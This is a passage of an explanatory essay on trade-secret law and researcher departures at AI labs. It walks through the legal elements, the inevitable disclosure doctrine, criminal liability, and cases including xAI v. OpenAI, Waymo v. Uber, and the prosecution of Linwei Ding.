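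A departure can also hurt the people who stay, even if no secrets leak. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) examined inventors whose collaborators died early, because such deaths have little to do with how well a project is going. Eight years later, the survivors earned 4% less than similar inventors, and their patent output, weighted by citations, was 15% lower. The effect may be smaller when a collaborator changes jobs, since the two can still talk. But a lab whose project stalls after a departure while a competitor speeds up should not assume a leak, because the slowdown may come from the remaining staff losing a good collaborator.

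This evidence favors free movement for a region or an industry, with the caveat that labs seldom patent the methods they most want to hide. A single lab, however, would gain most by keeping its own staff while hiring everyone else's, which is one reason for lawmakers rather than employers to set the rule.

### When the secret is in someone's head

Suppose a researcher spent a year at Lab A learning that a popular technique stops working on very large models. The researcher then moves to Lab B, where a new team proposes to spend $5 million testing that technique. Advising against the test would reveal Lab A's result, but keeping quiet would let colleagues waste the money, and they might notice the silence of the one person with relevant experience.

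Relying on memory is not a complete defense. In Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker (1999), Washington's supreme court held that a client list could be a trade secret even though a departing employee had memorized it. But courts also let people use their general skill and experience, and this researcher gained that experience during the same year of work as the memorized information.

Some American courts have dealt with the problem by delaying the new job. In PepsiCo v. Redmond (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a competing job at Quaker for about six months, because he could hardly make decisions there without relying on PepsiCo's plans. Lawyers call this reasoning the inevitable disclosure doctrine. A California appeals court rejected it in Whyte v. Schlage Lock (2002) because it would create a noncompete the employee had never agreed to. The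 federal trade secret statute also bars judges from blocking someone's employment merely because of what that person knows.

The hiring lab therefore has to draw its own line, and some contributions are much easier to classify than others.

| What the researcher does at Lab B | Skill or secret? |
|---|---|
| Quickly finds the bug in an unstable training run | Skill |
| Supplies an exact setting that Lab A found through unpublished experiments | Secret |
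| Warns that a technique fails on large models, because it did at Lab A | Probably a secret, if Lab A protected the result and nobody has published it |
| Has a feeling that the technique won't work | Nobody can say for certain |

In the third situation, the researcher can step out of the decision, and a manager can tell the team that this is routine for recent hires. The team might then run a small test first, as it perhaps should have done anyway. But if recent hires step out only when they know something relevant, the team can infer that from their absence, so the lab should keep them out of every decision on the subject for the same fixed period.

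The last situation has no such remedy. A researcher's intuition about which experiments to try comes from hundreds of results at several employers, and the researcher may not remember which were confidential. Lab A would struggle to prove that it owned a hunch, and Lab B is paying for that kind of judgment.

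## Taking a suspected leak to court

A lab may still have a good case over a file, a dataset or an exact training setting even if it can't prove it owned a researcher's hunch. But proving that an employee took something doesn't prove that a competitor did anything wrong. In June 2026 a federal judge permanently dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI without deciding whether any xAI engineer had stolen code.

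### What the plaintiff has to prove

Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has let the owner of a trade secret sue if the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, which covers almost anything an AI lab makes. California has its own statute, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff’s Motion* (2017), issued in a dispute between Uber and Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, treated the two statutes' definitions as essentially the same. A lab suing a competitor over a method for cleaning training data would have to establish four things.

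| What the lab must prove | Useful evidence | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The method is valuable because others don't know it | Dated experiments leading to specific settings that nobody has published | The lab describes the method so broadly that it covers what everyone does |
| The lab took reasonable steps to protect it | Access lists, confidentiality agreements, staff training | Anyone at the company could open the file |
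| Someone acquired, disclosed or used it by improper means or in breach of a duty | Download records, messages, a copy on a personal device | The person had permission, or only remembered the method |
| The competitor acquired or used it, and knew or had reason to know where it came from | Internal emails, or the same odd settings in the competitor's code | Most of this evidence is in the competitor's hands |

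A competitor that acquires a secret but never uses it is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained it through theft, bribery, deception or a breach of confidence. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful.

The plaintiff also has to prove that the information was secret. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* describes a case in which the trial judge wrongly told jurors that the defendant, XP Power, had to prove that outsiders could have lawfully discovered the claimed secrets. In July 2026 a divided federal appeals court overturned the $40 million verdict and ordered a new trial.

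A competitor that receives a trade secret by accident can become liable for using it once it learns that the information is a trade secret and was disclosed by mistake, unless it has materially changed its position before then. A specific letter from the owner can give the competitor that knowledge, so sending one can be useful long before a lawsuit. The owner generally has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it.

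If the lab wins, a judge can order the defendant to stop using the secret and to pay the lab an amount covering its losses and the defendant's gains. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the judge can award up to twice that amount in addition.

A lab in California must do more than argue that a former researcher will inevitably use what they know, because Whyte v. Schlage Lock rejected this "inevitable disclosure" doctrine as a de facto noncompete. Judges can still block threatened misappropriation. In Central Valley General Hospital v. Smith (2008), a California appeals court said that a threat could exist if someone who still has the secrets has misused some of them, intends to misuse them, or wrongly refuses to return them. A lab should therefore ask for its files back in writing, since a refusal helps its case.

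### How the criminal law differs

Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, federal prosecutors can bring charges of theft of trade secrets and of economic espionage. For theft, they must prove that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. For economic espionage, they must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one. The maximum prison term per count is 10 years for theft and 15 for espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

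Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, whereas a civil plaintiff only has to show that its claims are more likely true than not. But prosecutors don't have to show that a competitor received anything. The act also covers attempts and conspiracies, so someone can commit a crime by copying files for a start-up that never uses them.

Companies can be defendants too. On November 24, 2026, a US jury convicted the telecommunications company Huawei of conspiracy to steal trade secrets and of bank fraud (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*).

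A lab can report a theft to the FBI, but it can't control what happens next. A prosecution may interfere with the lab's own lawsuit, because a suspect who fears criminal charges can refuse to answer questions.

### xAI's suits against an engineer and against OpenAI

xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. It alleged that Li had copied confidential files that July, around the time Li accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI stock. According to xAI, Li later admitted at a meeting to taking files. In early September, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. No final ruling in that case appears to have become public since then, and the allegations against Li remain unproven.

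Later that September, xAI filed a separate suit against OpenAI, accusing it of poaching xAI employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. One of the main allegations was that Li had uploaded xAI's code to a personal account.

Lin dismissed this suit on February 24, 2026, but allowed xAI to revise it. She wrote that the complaint did not identify any misconduct by OpenAI and instead pointed to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). A group departure may justify an internal investigation, but people also leave together because they like working together or because one recommends the new employer to the rest.

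Sarah Tishler, a litigator quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, took the ruling to mean that hiring a competitor's staff is different from stealing its secrets. She said xAI had to show that OpenAI had received and used the secrets. The statute is slightly less strict, since knowing acquisition is enough, but in Lin's view xAI hadn't adequately alleged acquisition or use.

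xAI had three weeks to revise the complaint and asked for a six-month pause to investigate. OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin refused, saying that xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

#### The interview presentation

The revised complaint focused on Li's recruitment, including a presentation Li gave during the interviews. Lin dismissed it on June 15 without giving xAI another chance to revise it. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have revealed any.

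On the first point, Lin reasoned that asking someone to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Almost every technical interview includes such a question, so if it counted as inducement, a company could be sued over nearly any experienced engineer it interviewed. Asking about past work is quite different from requesting a particular internal file or telling a candidate to bring a prototype, as Apple alleges in its own suit against OpenAI.

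The second gap matters because a listener often can't tell which parts of a talk are confidential. If a candidate presents a way to make training more stable, the interviewers may assume it comes from a published paper or that the candidate has permission to discuss it. A slide marked "confidential", or a candidate who says "we haven't told anyone this", would give them reason to know otherwise.

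Lin ruled that xAI's allegations, even if true, didn't connect OpenAI to a theft. Like the judge who let Rippling's claims against Deel proceed, she was testing only the allegations, so she didn't decide whether Li took code or what Li told the interviewers.

The emails and interview notes that could show what a competitor knew are usually in the competitor's files, and a plaintiff can't normally demand them until its complaint survives a motion to dismiss. This rule stops companies from searching a rival's files on suspicion alone, but it also helps a rival that conceals the evidence well. Suing the former employee first is one way around this, because that person's devices may contain messages from the new employer.

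There appear to be no reports of an appeal by xAI. In July 2026 OpenAI asked for $1 million in legal fees, according to *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under the federal statute, a judge can make a plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees if it brought its claim in bad faith, but losing does not prove bad faith.

### How Waymo tied the theft to Uber

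Waymo had much better evidence in its case against Uber. Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, told a coworker in the summer of 2015 that Uber would be interested in buying the team that built Waymo's lidar, the laser sensors that map a car's surroundings. That December he downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files. He resigned without notice in January 2016, and Uber bought his new company, Otto, that August for about $680 million.

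Google didn't notice the download for about ten months. Waymo became suspicious when several employees left to join Levandowski in the summer of 2016, and a Google security engineer found the download that October.

The files gave Waymo a case against Levandowski but not yet against Uber. Then, in December 2016, a supplier mistakenly copied a Waymo employee on an email containing drawings of an Uber circuit board. Waymo thought the board closely resembled its own. It then made a public records request in Nevada and obtained a document in which Otto said it had built its own lidar. Waymo sued in February 2017.

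#### What Uber knew before the purchase

Two days after Levandowski resigned, Uber's internal emails referred to legal communications with him "in anticipation of litigation." In March 2016 Uber hired the investigations firm Stroz Friedberg to examine his devices. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Key Filing Made in Fight Between Alphabet, Uber* (2017), the firm reported that Levandowski still had Google's code, design files and 50,000 emails, and had opened some of the files as recently as the day the investigators interviewed him. They also caught him trying to empty the trash on his computer.

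Uber's lawyers had this report before the purchase, but Uber said that neither its board nor its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, had received it. The report also covered five disks of Google data that Levandowski said he had told Uber about and later destroyed. According to Engadget's *Court filing shows what former Waymo engineer allegedly took to Uber* (2017), Kalanick reportedly said he "wanted nothing to do with the disks," which would mean he knew they existed, whether or not he read the report. Bill Gurley, a former Uber director, testified that he would have voted against the purchase if he had seen the report. A lab that commissions a similar report before buying a start-up should give it to the directors who vote on the deal.

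Uber said it had commissioned the report to keep Google's property out, and that 60 hours of inspections had found no Google material at the company. The report didn't show that Uber had possessed or used the files.

#### The matching design

Judge William Alsup gave weight to specific matches between Uber's and Waymo's lidar designs in his May 2017 order. Both used exactly the same figure for one detail of how the laser diodes sat on the circuit board. Waymo said it had chosen that figure through months of trial and error. An Uber engineer explained Uber's figure by saying it was easy to type, which Alsup didn't find credible. A second part of the layout also matched, and he called the match "striking evidence" that some of Waymo's information had reached Uber's designs.

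The judge was much less impressed by the rest of Waymo's case. He found its patent claims too weak to support an order. He also found that some of the 121 trade secrets Waymo listed were general engineering principles, and he dismissed one as "Optics 101." An AI lab could make the same mistake by claiming "filtering training data for quality" as a trade secret instead of the exact thresholds it spent months finding.

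Because this was an order before trial, Alsup needed to find only serious questions about whether Uber had misappropriated secrets, along with a risk of harm that money couldn't repair. He required Uber to:

- take Levandowski off all lidar work
- do everything in its power to get the files returned
- identify everyone who had seen or heard any part of them
- list every conversation, written or spoken, in which Levandowski had mentioned lidar to Uber's staff or suppliers

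He didn't stop Uber from using the two matching design features, because the burden on Uber would have been out of proportion to the evidence so far.

#### The settlement, the conviction and the pardon

The companies settled on February 9, 2018, four days after the trial began, so the jury never decided whether Uber had used any of Waymo's trade secrets. Fortune's *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet’s Waymo Unit* (2018) reports that Waymo received 0.34% of Uber's equity, worth about $245 million at the agreed valuation, and that Uber promised not to use Waymo's confidential information in its hardware or software.

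Prosecutors charged Levandowski in 2019 with 33 counts of trade secret theft, and he pleaded guilty to one. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, that count concerned an internal document tracking the project's status, which he admitted taking to benefit himself and Uber. A status document is close to what an AI lab would call a roadmap. Alsup sentenced him in August 2020 to 18 months in prison, a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he began his prison term.

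Levandowski's plea proves that he stole a trade secret for his own and Uber's benefit, but not that Uber's engineers used that document or any of the 14,000 files.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centers that train its AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He took more than 1,000 files, including designs for Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

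Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. By May 2023 Ding had founded and was running another Chinese company, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about Rongshu or Zhisuan, although his employment agreement barred outside work related to Google's business.

#### How Google missed the copying

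Google had many of the safeguards a lab might want. It logged file transfers, restricted the material to people who needed it, and compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges. But Ding's job gave him a legitimate reason to open the files, and he changed their form before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

Google detected a smaller set of uploads in early December 2023, while Ding was in China. On December 8 he told an investigator that he had saved the files as a record of his work and had no plans to leave Google. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier files or the two companies. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and on December 26 he resigned.

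Around December 29, Google learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as the company's chief executive. Google then suspended his access, searched his full history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on days when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this.

Google apparently had the records it needed on December 8 but relied on Ding's statement for another three weeks. When a lab catches someone moving confidential files to a personal account, it should search the person's earlier transfers before accepting an explanation. It should also look for unreported outside roles, some of which may be public.

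#### The verdict and the sentence

A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jury took three hours to decide. Ding's lawyers had argued that he copied personal notes to help him remember his work, and was only doing what many Silicon Valley founders do before leaving an employer. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone, according to The Wire China.

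The partial acquittal came in August, when Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew he would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding had cited Chinese national policy in a presentation for investors and applied to a government talent program, but a founder might do both simply to raise money.

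On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison and two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives the fine as $25,000. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Ding is appealing, according to *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (MLex).

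### The cases compared

| Case | Tie | What the person took | Main evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI v. Li | Job offer from OpenAI | Confidential files, including code (alleged) | An admission at a meeting, according to xAI | No known final ruling |
| xAI v. OpenAI | Eight employees who left for OpenAI | Source code and other information (alleged) | The departures, and Li's interviews and presentation | Dismissed for good in June 2026 |
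| Waymo v. Uber | Talks with Uber about buying a start-up, then a senior job there | More than 14,000 files | Download records, the report Uber commissioned, matching circuit-board designs | Settled for about $245 million in equity |
| United States v. Levandowski | Same | One project status document (admitted) | Guilty plea | 18-month sentence, then a pardon |
| United States v. Ding | Hidden roles at two Chinese start-ups | More than 1,000 files | Upload records, false statements to Google, pitches to investors | Convicted of theft and sentenced to a year minus a day; appeal pending |

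All of these ties involved a new job or a business, and none of the cases depended on a romance or a friendship. Of the companies in these cases, only Waymo had persuasive evidence against a competitor, and it got some of it because a supplier sent an email to the wrong person.

Download records can show that an employee took a file, but a plaintiff usually needs something from the other company to show where it went. In Rippling's suit against Deel, the alleged link to the competitor came from a trap Rippling set rather than from ordinary file logs.

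### What a court can and can't repair

Courts deal best with files and with uses that an expert can identify. A judge can order someone to return a laptop, let a specialist search an account, or move an engineer to a different project. If a competitor's code contains the same unusual settings as the lab's, the judge can order the competitor to remove them or pay for having used them.

Even then, the order may come too late. Alsup warned that Levandowski could consult the files at home without putting them on an Uber server, and that such misuse might be "virtually untraceable." Uber could explain any sudden progress as the work of a brilliant engineer. Alsup tried to address this by demanding a list of conversations. The demand was practical because it covered one man, one technology and one company, but the list's accuracy still depended on what people remembered and were willing to admit.

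A conversation between partners is much harder to deal with in court. Suppose a researcher at Lab A tells a spouse at Lab B that a promising technique fails on very large models, and the spouse persuades Lab B to cancel its own test. The researcher has probably broken a duty to Lab A. Lab B might also be liable, because courts sometimes hold a company responsible for what its employees do in the course of their work, even if its executives knew nothing about it.

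Lab A would have trouble proving any of this. There may be no file or message, and the only two witnesses are married to each other. Federal courts generally recognize a privilege for confidential communications between spouses, with an exception for couples who commit a crime together, so Lab A might not be able to make either of them describe the conversation. Unmarried partners have no such privilege, but they could still say they don't remember. Lab B used the secret by deciding not to run an experiment, so there is no product for an expert to inspect.

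If Lab A somehow won, a judge could order Lab B to pay the money it saved by canceling the test, but Lab B's staff would still know that the technique fails.

### Why lawsuits are a poor sample of leaks

A leak reaches court only if the owner notices it, can trace it and thinks a public lawsuit is worthwhile. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 leaks involve copied files and 800 are conversations. Labs notice a quarter of the copied files (50) and 1% of the conversations (8). They have enough evidence to sue over 25 of the file leaks and one of the conversations. So 25 of the 26 possible lawsuits involve files, even though four out of five leaks were conversations. Real court cases probably overrepresent copied files too.

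Some good cases also stay private. Many employment contracts require arbitration, which is usually confidential. Waymo pursued Levandowski in a separate arbitration before it sued Uber. A company may also prefer to settle quietly, because a lawsuit would reveal its weak security to investors and let the competitor's lawyers and experts examine the secrets it is trying to protect.

Criminal prosecutors have limited time and can choose cases with many files, clear lies or a foreign connection. Ding's case had all three. They are unlikely to be interested in a researcher who tells a friend across town about a failed experiment.

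Court records can also exaggerate the problem, since a company can sue over a leak that never happened. It might do so, for example, to slow a rival's hiring or frighten employees who are thinking of leaving. Anyone counting leaks from court filings should therefore separate admissions and convictions from complaints. Of the five cases in the table, only the two prosecutions ended with a finding or an admission that someone had stolen a secret, and neither established that a competing company had used it.
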